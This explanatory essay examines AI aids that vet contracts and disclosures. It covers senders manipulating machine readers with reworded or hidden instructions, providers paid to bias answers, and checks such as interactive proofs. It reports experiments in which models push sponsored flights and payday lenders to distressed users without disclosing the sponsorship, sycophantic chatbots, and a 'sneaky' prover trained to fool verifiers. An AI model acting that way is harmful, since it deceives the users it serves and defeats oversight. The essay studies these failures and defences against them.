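An aid should treat the contents of a document as material to read, not as instructions to follow. Microsoft tries to enforce this by separating outside content from the user's instructions and filtering out known kinds of attack. It also lets users inspect and delete what their assistant remembers. It does not report how much each safeguard helps, but says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. These measures would not stop a firm from rewording a clause or moving it to the middle of a report, because neither change adds an instruction that could be filtered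 out.

The obvious defence against testing is to limit how many drafts a firm can run through the aid. In the table, cutting the limit from fifteen wordings to three reduces the risk after a clean report from 26.4 to 10.9 per cent. The limit would be hard to enforce for an aid that anyone can use, since a firm could open several accounts or build an imitation of the aid. The imitation may not need to be exact, since Harris and colleagues also analyse imperfect simulations.

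The listener could instead add a second, private aid that firms can't test against. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, makes mistakes independently, and is unaffected by wording designed for the first. If she signs only what both aids pass, her risk in the example with 80 per cent of harmful contracts reworded falls from 27 per cent to 3.7 per cent. But she also rejects almost 10 per cent of the harmless contracts instead of 5.

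If half of the reworded contracts also deceive the second aid every time, her risk is still 17 per cent. Variety therefore helps only if the aids have different weaknesses. Two products built on the same language model may share weaknesses. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing an aid and checking its error rates for the people who depend on it.

Legal liability gives senders a reason not to manipulate machine readers. Cao and colleagues found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits were more restrained in cutting negative words, which suggests that the threat of legal action has some effect even on such subtle choices of wording. Hidden instructions should be easier to deter this way, because they serve no purpose for a human reader and their presence is evidence of what the sender intended.

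Reordering a report is harder to punish, because every sentence may be true and the company can say it preferred the new order. Levy thinks the US regulator should focus less on the length of reports and more on how managers bias their statements for AI readers. One option is to make firms keep records of the drafts they test on AI systems. An investigator could then check how many versions a firm tried before publishing one, as the buyer of a medical device should ask how many trials the maker ran.

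## Whose interests the aid serves, and what competition between providers can fix

A firm with a harmful contract can try to get it past an aid by rewording it or hiding instructions in it. Sometimes the firm doesn't need to, because the aid already serves someone other than its user. The aid's provider may earn money from senders or be a sender itself. Training may have given the aid goals that differ from the user's, or the aid may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the contract.

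### Providers that earn money from senders

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026. By the end of August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by late October.

Advertisements need not affect advice. OpenAI chooses them with a separate system from the one that writes ChatGPT's answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Other designs would sell influence over the answers. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes to find the "brand-specific neurons" that affect how readily a model recommends a brand, and to let advertisers bid for the platform to adjust them. In tests, stronger adjustments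 made the brand more prominent in the model's answers. The auction discourages adjustments that make answers much worse, but a user would have no obvious way to tell from an answer that someone had paid to influence it.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues to test how readily models favour sponsors. They told each model that it worked for a flight-booking site with three sponsoring airlines. A user who wanted to fly to Mumbai had two options with similar schedules, a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700. Ten models with downloadable weights recommended the sponsored flight 47 per cent of the time on average, with rates from 17 to 81 per cent. When the user asked to book a non-sponsoring airline, these models brought up a sponsored alternative 42 per cent of the time. In 72 per cent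 of those cases, they did not make the sponsorship clear.

Users could protect themselves from the expensive flight by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut the rate from 47 to 1 per cent. But a table helps only if the harm shows up in it, as a price does. Maier and colleagues also told the models to promote payday lenders, then had a user say they were in financial distress. The ten models promoted a lender in 96 per cent of trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200. These experiments show that models will serve a sponsor when told to, but they don't show that the providers of real assistants give such instructions.

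### Other sources of disloyalty

Some providers have something of their own to sell. Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026) reports that Amazon and Alibaba, which run online shops themselves, are building AI agents to help people shop. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain OpenAI's terms of service is also relying on a provider with a stake in the answer. In *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, Pasquale and Carter (2025) predict that if aids begin to refuse intrusive privacy terms, companies that depend on personal data will join forces to promote their own aids, which will play down the risks. App stores might then rank the lenient aids above the strict ones.

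An aid can also work against its user's interests when nobody profits from it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people discussed 30 kinds of decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the user was already inclined to do. Such an aid will tend to reassure a listener who wants to sign a contract and alarm one who does not, so it fails listeners most when their first impression is wrong.

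Finally, an aid may make the same mistakes as the sender's AI or other aids. If a firm drafts a contract with the same model that the listener uses to check it, the aid will probably miss a harmful clause that the drafting model missed. Switching to another company's model may not solve this. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models from three providers as agents that operate websites. All were highly susceptible to nudges, which are design choices, such as a preselected option, that steer people without forbidding anything. Having the agents reason more changed which nudges worked best on them but did not make them immune. This is evidence of a shared weakness, but the study did not measure how often two models would miss the same clause.

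That frequency matters a great deal to someone who uses two aids. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of contracts are harmful, and an aid misses 10 per cent of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the rest. If two aids make independent mistakes, a contract that both pass has a 0.5 per cent chance of being harmful. If the second aid misses half of the harmful contracts that the first one misses, the chance is 2.3 per cent. If the two always agree, it is 4.3 per cent, the same as with one aid.

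### The cost of doubt

Usually the listener doesn't know whether her aid is loyal. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the provider takes money from firms to pass every contract. In a thousand contracts, a loyal aid passes 30 harmful and 665 harmless ones, while a corrupt aid passes all 300 harmful and 700 harmless ones. Weighting these by 80 and 20 per cent, she should expect 84 harmful contracts among 756 passed, so a contract that her aid passes has an 11.1 per cent chance of being harmful.

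| Chance that the aid passes everything | Risk after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 19.5% |

Her doubt matters only when the aid reports no problem. A corrupt aid of this kind never flags anything, so a flagged contract is still 89 per cent likely to be harmful.

Now suppose a harmless contract gains her $100 and a harmful one costs her $1,000. If she were sure the aid was loyal, signing what it passed would gain her $36.50 per contract on average. With a 20 per cent chance of corruption, the same policy would lose her $16.80. She would do better to sign nothing, which makes the aid worthless to her even though it is probably loyal. Knowing for certain whether it was loyal would be worth $29.20 per contract.

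She could catch such crude corruption herself. Ten clean reports in a row would raise her suspicion from 20 to 90 per cent, and a single warning would remove it. A clever provider would therefore check most contracts honestly and give automatic clean reports only to firms that pay. Its honest warnings would earn her trust, which it could then sell. Firms with harmful contracts would also have the most reason to pay, so a clean report on a paying firm's contract might be worse than no report.

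### Duties of loyalty

One reply is to make disloyalty illegal. Pasquale and Carter discuss several ways to do this for aids that handle privacy terms.

The lightest remedy is disclosure. Model rules from the European Law Institute would require a provider to reveal conflicts of interest before a consumer agrees to use its digital assistant. Pasquale and Carter doubt that this would achieve much, because consumers are reluctant to read disclosures and often can't judge what they imply. The aid is supposed to solve both of these problems.

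A licensing system would require providers to show, before release, that they had protected the aid against bias and made its workings sufficiently transparent. A regulator would need the skill to test these claims and would probably have to retest them as models change. Alternatively, the law could treat aids as fiduciaries, like trustees, and require them to put their users' interests first. This would go beyond disclosure, because a provider could not excuse a biased recommendation by admitting to the bias. But somebody would have to detect the breach, and the users who most need the aid may find that difficult.

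The duty would also have to cover how an aid presents choices. Personalised agents could make up for people's unwillingness to read privacy policies, but they could also restrict people's freedom of choice by nudging them towards particular decisions. Pasquale and Carter cite Christoph Busch's article "Consumer Law for AI Agents" (2025) for both points.

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (*Terms of (Ab)Use*, 2026) read the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. None gave any assurance of accuracy, and all made users liable for what the AI produced. A duty of loyalty would do little for users unless it overrode such terms. The user also needs a remedy when an aid that acts for her makes a mistake. Pasquale and Carter note that US law lets electronic agents make binding contracts, so she may have to honour an agreement her aid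 wrongly accepted, and it is unclear when she could recover her loss from the developer.

Governments could also build or subsidise aids. Pasquale and Carter point to Direct File, the US government's tax-filing software, as a precedent. They would also welcome aids from organisations such as Consumer Reports, which relies on subscriptions and foundation grants, but they think truly useful aids will probably not spread widely without government help.

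A loyal aid can do little if senders shut it out. In 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser agent from shopping on customers' behalf, accusing it of posing as a human user and entering accounts without Amazon's permission. The law professor Rory Van Loo told Bloomberg Law that the law should ensure both that such helpers truly help and that they are able to. Lauren Willis, another law professor, doubts the whole approach. "If it's a tech war, the businesses are going to win," she said. She would prefer rules for the websites themselves, such as standard, recognisable cancellation buttons.

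### How disloyal aids could keep each other honest

A different reply, from economic theory, doesn't require any provider to be loyal. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when several AIs with their own goals would serve a user as well as a single AI that shared her goals exactly.

In this model, each provider commits to a policy for how its AI will talk to users. The user knows these policies, talks to the AIs and then chooses an action a. Her payoff u(a, y) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on her action and the true state of the world y. The AIs have information about y that she lacks. Each AI i has its own payoff Uᵢ(a, y), which also depends on her action.

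The condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to hers. There must be weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative, that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the AIs' goals. The condition therefore requires the user's goals to lie within ε of this hull, apart from a constant, but it doesn't require any single AI's goals to be close to hers.

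Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AIs that drug companies have built or sponsored. To add numbers, suppose there are three companies with one drug each, and that a treatment is worth between 0 and 0.7 to the patient. The doctor's payoff is the patient's benefit. Each AI's payoff is the same, plus 0.3 if she prescribes its own company's drug. Any of the three would therefore recommend its own company's drug over one that was better for the patient by 0.2. But whichever drug she prescribes, exactly one AI gets the extra 0.3, so the average of the three payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 leaves the doctor's payoff, so ε is zero.

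To see why this helps her, suppose the companies have settled on policies that leave her worse off than a perfectly aligned AI would. Any one of them could switch to telling her which treatment is best. She would then prescribe it, whichever company had told her, and be better off. The average of the companies' payoffs moves with hers, so it would rise too, and at least one company would gain by switching. The original policies were therefore not an equilibrium, where no company can do better by changing only its own policy.

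### Three guarantees

The first theorem turns this argument into a bound. If a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user her best action, then in every equilibrium she gets at least what that AI would have given her, minus 2ε. One ε comes from comparing her payoff with the providers' average under honesty, and the other from the same comparison in equilibrium.

The second theorem concerns an imperfectly rational user. For a fixed number of rounds, she talks with the AIs and truthfully tells each one how good she currently thinks each action is. She then chooses with some randomness, picking action a with probability proportional to exp(λμₐ), where μₐ is her estimate of the action's value. A higher λ means that she more strongly favours the actions she rates higher. The randomness lowers her expected payoff by at most ln(n)/λ with n actions, or about 0.055 with three actions and a λ of 20.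 The theorem also requires that her information and the AIs' information be substitutes, roughly meaning that learning one makes the other less useful. Her expected payoff then falls short of the best possible by at most the sum of 2ε, the loss from randomness, and an error that shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

The constants in that last term are enormous. With three actions, the published formula guarantees her nothing until the conversation has lasted more than 100 million billion rounds. Real conversations might do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes that she chooses erratically but draws the right conclusions from everything she hears, whereas someone who overlooks a footnote or counts a trial twice has wrong estimates before making any choice.

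In the third theorem, the user evaluates all the AIs and then deals only with the one that serves her best on average. She again gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would have given her, minus 2ε, and this time the theorem makes no assumption about how much such an AI could teach her. This version seems the most practical, because an organisation with thousands of past cases could do the evaluation for her. But the choice must be based on results. People can prefer an aid that doesn't improve their answers, as they did with TermSight, and a market in which users pick the aid they like best could reward sycophancy.

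### Do rival AIs cover a user's goals?

Collina and colleagues tested the convex-hull condition by comparing the best weighted combination of many AIs with the best single AI. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 ethical scenarios using instructions that stood in for a person's values. The 100 "misaligned" AIs were the same model with reworded instructions. The best combination's error was 52 per cent lower than the best single AI's. In another test, 100 AI versions rated films, and the target was the average rating from real people. The best combination reduced the error by 71 per cent, but a simple average of all 100 did worse than the best single AI. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' survey answers better than any one model did.

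These results support the idea that a mixture can be closer to a user than any of its parts. But the researchers used the person's known preferences to find the weights, and they measured average error, while the condition as stated limits the largest error. In the ethics test, the same model played both the person and the AIs, so a blind spot of that model could not show up as an error.

A separate simulation covered the equilibria themselves, with up to six AIs in small invented markets and one based on film ratings. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and often better. In most cases, much of the benefit came from adding a second AI.

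### Where the assumptions may fail

The user has to know each provider's policy. Collina and colleagues suggest that she learns it from which product she is using and how it has behaved in the past. But all six services that Pandit and colleagues examined reserve the right to change without notice. A model's behaviour may also change while its name stays the same. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71 per cent of the time in Wu and colleagues' original results and 45 per cent of the time when Maier and colleagues repeated the test, perhaps because OpenAI had altered the model in between. Auditors can track such changes only if they test what consumers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, argues that this means testing the public websites and not the interfaces for software developers.

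Providers must also respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show what happens when they don't, using the example of a judge and two lawyers, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, whose combined goals add up to the judge's. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor, who thinks only he will speak, reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer designs a report that labels all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. Half of the defendants with that label are therefore innocent, which is just enough for the judge to acquit them all. Even with both reports, she is right only two-thirds of the time, as she would be if she convicted everybody. If the lawyers responded to each other, she would always be right in equilibrium, because the prosecutor would gain by exposing the guilty defendants whom the defence had labelled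 innocent.

Another assumption is that all the AIs have the same information, but a shop's assistant may know much more about its own products than about a rival's. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study senders who each see only their own part of the truth. Suppose two sellers each have a good product half the time, independently, and a buyer takes the more promising one if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be good. If both sellers are honest, each makes a sale 37.5 per cent of the time. If one says nothing while the other is honest, the silent seller makes a sale whenever the other's product is bad, which is 50 per cent of the time. Each seller therefore has a reason to stop being honest. Teja and colleagues prove that the buyer can restore honesty by committing to a decision rule in advance. In this example, she could refuse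 to buy any product that its seller had not shown to be good. An aid could hold her to that rule when she was tempted to break it.

The theorems also assume that providers don't collude. This matters less when the convex-hull condition holds exactly, because an agreement that leaves every provider better off also raises their weighted average, and so leaves the user better off. Side payments complicate this, because one provider could compensate another for a loss. But the greater danger is an interest common to all the providers but not the user.

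The doctor's three companies have such an interest if she can also prescribe nothing. No company makes "no drug", so the average of their payoffs overvalues every prescription by 0.1 relative to leaving the patient alone. The best choice of c halves this error, giving an ε of 0.05, so under the guarantee the doctor can still lose up to 0.1. If each company expects a third of the prescriptions, none has any reason to tell her when a drug would leave the patient worse off by less than 0.1. Adding a fourth drug company would shrink this error only if the companies' total gain from each prescription stayed the same.

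Independent mistakes in training cause less trouble because they tend to cancel out as the number of AIs grows. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many AIs are enough. With three actions and ten possible states, 355 independently trained AIs would bring ε down to 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Fewer might be enough, but only a handful of companies train leading models, and their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Adding more AIs would not average out a fault they all shared. All twelve models in Maier and colleagues' experiment promoted payday lenders to people in financial distress in at least 79 per cent of trials. If every provider had lenders among its sponsors, a borrower who tried several assistants would probably get the same advice from each.

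## Checks that work without trusting the AI

If an assistant tells a borrower that a loan will cost $2,340 in interest, she can check the figure by redoing the sum, no matter which lenders sponsor the assistant. Redoing the work is practical only for small claims. For larger ones, the theory of interactive proofs offers checks that work whatever the AI's motives.

### Questions that a false claim rarely survives

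In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier questions the prover before deciding whether to accept the claim. The prover corresponds to the sender and the verifier to the listener. The verifier picks questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example with two networks, each made of 100 numbered points with lines between them. The prover claims that the networks differ, meaning that no renumbering turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose a network, shuffles its numbers and asks the prover which one it chose. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they don't, the shuffled copy contains no clue, and the prover can only guess. A false claim survives 20 such questions less than one time in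 a million.

A good interactive proof has two properties:

- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover, however clever or dishonest, can get the verifier to accept it, except with a small probability.
- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest and capable prover can get her to accept it with high probability.

An aid's miss rate and false alarm rate measure similar failures, but only on the documents tested. Soundness covers every possible message, including one a sender has designed to get past the check.

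### An error that half the questions expose

A manufacturer makes 20 products from 20 kinds of part, which it can buy from any of 20 suppliers. Table A lists how many of each part go into each product, and table B lists each supplier's price for each part. The manufacturer claims that table C gives the cost of each product's parts from each supplier. Table C should be the matrix product of A and B, which takes 8,000 multiplications to compute the ordinary way.

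Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quicker test in 1977. The verifier chooses a random group of suppliers by tossing a coin for each one, then works out each product's total cost across that group in two ways. First she adds up the figures in C. Then she adds up the group's prices for each part in B and uses A to turn these sums into product costs. If C is correct, the two totals for each product always agree.

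Now suppose C overstates one product's cost with one supplier by $1. The totals for that product differ by $1 whenever the group includes that supplier, which happens half the time. Several errors might cancel out, but in at most half of the groups. If a supplier's column contains an error, we can pair each group that includes that supplier with the same group without it. Adding the supplier changes the gap between the totals for the affected product, so the gap can be zero for at most one group in each pair.

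Each test therefore catches an error at least half the time. Five tests leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing it, and ten leave less than 1 in 1,000. For tables this small, five tests take about three-quarters as much arithmetic as the full calculation. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, they take about 30 million steps instead of 2 billion. These odds hold even if the manufacturer is dishonest, as long as it finalises the tables before the verifier tosses her coins.

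### One bad clause in fifty

Suppose instead that an AI claims that none of a contract's 50 clauses is harmful, when one is. The listener draws clauses at random and reads them carefully. Each draw has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the harmful clause, so after five draws she will have missed it 90 per cent of the time. The chance of missing it after n draws is (49/50)ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at 149 draws. Reading all 50 would be quicker and would leave no doubt. Even if she never draws the same clause twice, she has to read 48 to get the chance below 5 per cent.

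| Harmful clauses out of 50 | Draws needed, with repeats | Draws needed, without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 48 |
| 5 | 29 | 22 |
| 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 |

Random checks are efficient only when an error shows up in many places. A wrong figure in the cost table affects at least half of the possible questions, but a single harmful clause, which may be all a dishonest drafter needs, affects only the questions about it.

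An error can sometimes be spread out so that a random check is likely to find it. Suppose we write each of a contract's 50 clauses as a number and find the polynomial of degree 49 or less that passes through all 50 numbers. Changing any clause gives a different polynomial, which can agree with the original at no more than 49 points. Comparing the two at a point chosen at random from a million will therefore reveal the change at least 99.995 per cent of the time. A listener could use this to confirm that the contract on her screen is the one her aid read. But the method only detects differences between two texts, so somebody still has to judge each clause to find out whether it is harmful.

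A famous theorem uses polynomials of this kind to show that a single prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same large class that perfect debaters could settle. The method requires the whole calculation to be spelled out, which is impossible if part of it is a person's judgement.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study calculations that call on such judgements, using a long legal contract as an example. They cite a proof that no efficient check with a single prover works for all such calculations. If the result depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check every one. Their method works when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong. The smaller that fraction, the more judgements she has to check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) has a similar restriction.

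Chen and colleagues consider this a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer means little. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This wouldn't help with the contract, because even if five people judged each of the 50 clauses, three wrong answers out of 250 could reverse the verdict if all three concerned the same clause. The assumption suits broad claims better, such as a firm saying it resolved most of its 10,000 complaints.

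### A person as the verifier

The verifier in the classical theory is a program that never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person who has limited time and sometimes gets a check wrong. In their main example, an AI draws up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The review works as follows:

1. The organiser lists everything the schedule must satisfy, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. The schedule and the list then stay fixed.
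2. In each round she picks a requirement at random. The AI points to the relevant entries, and she compares them with the original records.
3. If the check fails, she rejects the claim. If it passes, she increases an evidence score, which starts at 1.
4. She accepts the claim when the score reaches a threshold she set in advance, and rejects it if she runs out of rounds first.

Two numbers determine how much the score rises. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check she carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every mistake she makes lets the false claim through. A false claim therefore passes with a probability of at most

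r = 1 − c(1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/r. To keep the probability of ever accepting a false claim at or below δ, she sets the threshold at 1/δ. For a 5 per cent risk, she needs a score of 20.

If the claim is false, each round multiplies the score by 1/r with a probability of at most r, and otherwise sets it to zero. The score's average therefore never rises above 1, so it can reach 20 in at most one case in twenty. The persuasion bound uses the same step, but it holds only if the listener also knows how the sender chooses messages. Here she only needs to know how good her checks are, and the guarantee holds however the AI adapts its answers.

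A true claim can also fail the review, because in each round the AI must give an adequate answer and the organiser must carry out the check correctly. If these have probabilities of at least a and c, the chance of accepting a true claim after n rounds is at least (a × c)ⁿ. This lower bound falls with each added round, so longer reviews may reject more true claims, even though they let through fewer false ones.

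Zhang and colleagues apply this to Freivalds' test on 20-by-20 tables. They assume that the AI answers adequately 99 per cent of the time and that the reviewer divides a fixed amount of effort among the checks. These assumptions imply the following limits.

| Checks | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
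| 6 | 1.7% | 86.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.8% |

If a checker wants to accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones, only a review with five checks is sure to meet both targets. Multiplying the tables in full would be an exact check, but she is assumed to do it correctly only 93.8 per cent of the time, which could let through 6.2 per cent of false claims. If full multiplication were half as mentally demanding as assumed, it would also meet both targets. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

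The conference schedule has the same problem as the contract. If there are 100 requirements and the organiser carries out 90 per cent of checks correctly, a claim must pass 332 random checks before she can accept it at the 5 per cent level. If she spends four out of every five rounds following up suspicious entries, which is not guaranteed to produce evidence, the claim must pass 1,663 checks. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much easier.

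The guarantee has two further limits. It holds only if the organiser is reliable on every answer the AI might give, including accurate answers worded to confuse her. An average success rate from a user test doesn't establish this. The guarantee also covers only one fixed claim, so a sender who can revise and resubmit, such as a firm testing drafts of a contract on an aid, gets another chance to pass with each version.

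### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues report simulations of the protocol in which one AI plays the prover and another plays the verifier. It has not been tested with people. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) contains most of the simulations. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with a few smaller claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim. The table counts an answer as accepted only if the prover never changed it. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder.

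| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

On the harder questions, Haiku's acceptance did not show that an answer was right. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the claims that mattered. In another test, Sonnet had the right answer to each GPQA question but was instructed to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6 per cent of these wrong answers, and 9 per cent when Sonnet also had the information that it faced a smaller model.

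These rates don't test the theorem, because the AI verifier chose its own questions and when to stop, while the theorem requires checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Sedoc and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantees do not carry over to ordinary language models.

### Proofs that a program can check

For some claims, the prover can write out a proof that a program checks line by line, so no conversation is needed. Lean is a language and checker for mathematical proofs, and Dafny checks that code meets its written specification. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, and the checker can be much simpler than the AI that found it.

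Shu and colleagues tested how well AI agents can supply such proofs. They created 100 tasks, of which 36 needed a single piece of evidence, 40 needed several rounds of questions, and 24 used Lean, Dafny or a similar real-world checker. The chance that a verifier would accept a false claim was at most one in eight million. GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the verifier on 62 of the 100 tasks on average, including 16 of the 24 with real-world checkers.

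All the claims in these tasks were true, and Sol had proved each one within ten minutes with a reference solution. The failures were therefore of completeness, meaning that true claims went unproved. In eight of the 40 tasks with several rounds, Sol found the right method but didn't complete an acceptable proof. A listener who treated every unproved claim as false would have wrongly rejected more than a third of the claims.

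A proof checker also verifies only the formal statement it is given. Suppose a lender proves that "no fee exceeds 2 per cent of the loan", but the formal version doesn't count "service charges" as fees. The proof is valid but still misleads the borrower. She can skip the proof, which may run to thousands of lines, but she or someone she trusts must read the definitions.

### Training models to write checkable answers

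Most answers come as ordinary prose, which no program can check with certainty. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make such answers easier to check. They first trained a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. Its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds to judge each one made more mistakes.

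They then trained a large prover against a much smaller verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover alternated between a "helpful" role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, in which it was rewarded for convincing incorrect ones. Each new verifier also learned from the tricks used in earlier rounds.

Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The training therefore also produces a model that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions. Knowing that checkable answers are possible does not protect a listener if the sender uses the sneaky model.

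Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the earlier method's accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only for correctness. They instead train one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution in checkable form without changing the answer. In their tests, on small and old models, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for their version of the earlier method. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

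Both methods need training problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that clear writing might carry over to subjects without such problems, but did not test this. They also tried only a limited set of attacks on the verifier, so no bound like δ applies.

### What a sender can put in checkable form

Many disclosures contain parts that a listener or her aid could check in these ways, but each check leaves something to trust.

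| Claim | Possible check | What the listener must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| The listed fees come to $4,120 | Redo the sum | That the list is complete |
| Cancelling never costs more than $50 | A machine-checked proof, with the terms written as a program | That the program matches the contract |
| Most of 10,000 complaints were resolved | A random sample of complaints | That the records are complete and accurate |
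| The report covers every registered trial | A comparison with the register | That the firm ran no unregistered trials |
| No term is unfair | None | Somebody's judgement |

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, a food company could prove that a recipe contains no nuts without revealing the recipe. The company could then no longer point to the need to protect a trade secret as an innocent reason for silence, so buyers would have more reason to be suspicious if it declined to provide such a proof. Buyers would still have to trust that the factory follows that recipe.

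Fairness is different because people can agree on every fact about a contract term and still disagree about whether it is fair. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude contested judgements from their method. They also exclude claims whose evidence is unavailable. A regulator could replace "fair" with precise rules, such as a ban on fees above $20, and a program could then check whether a contract follows them. But a firm could comply with that ban and still charge $19 every week.
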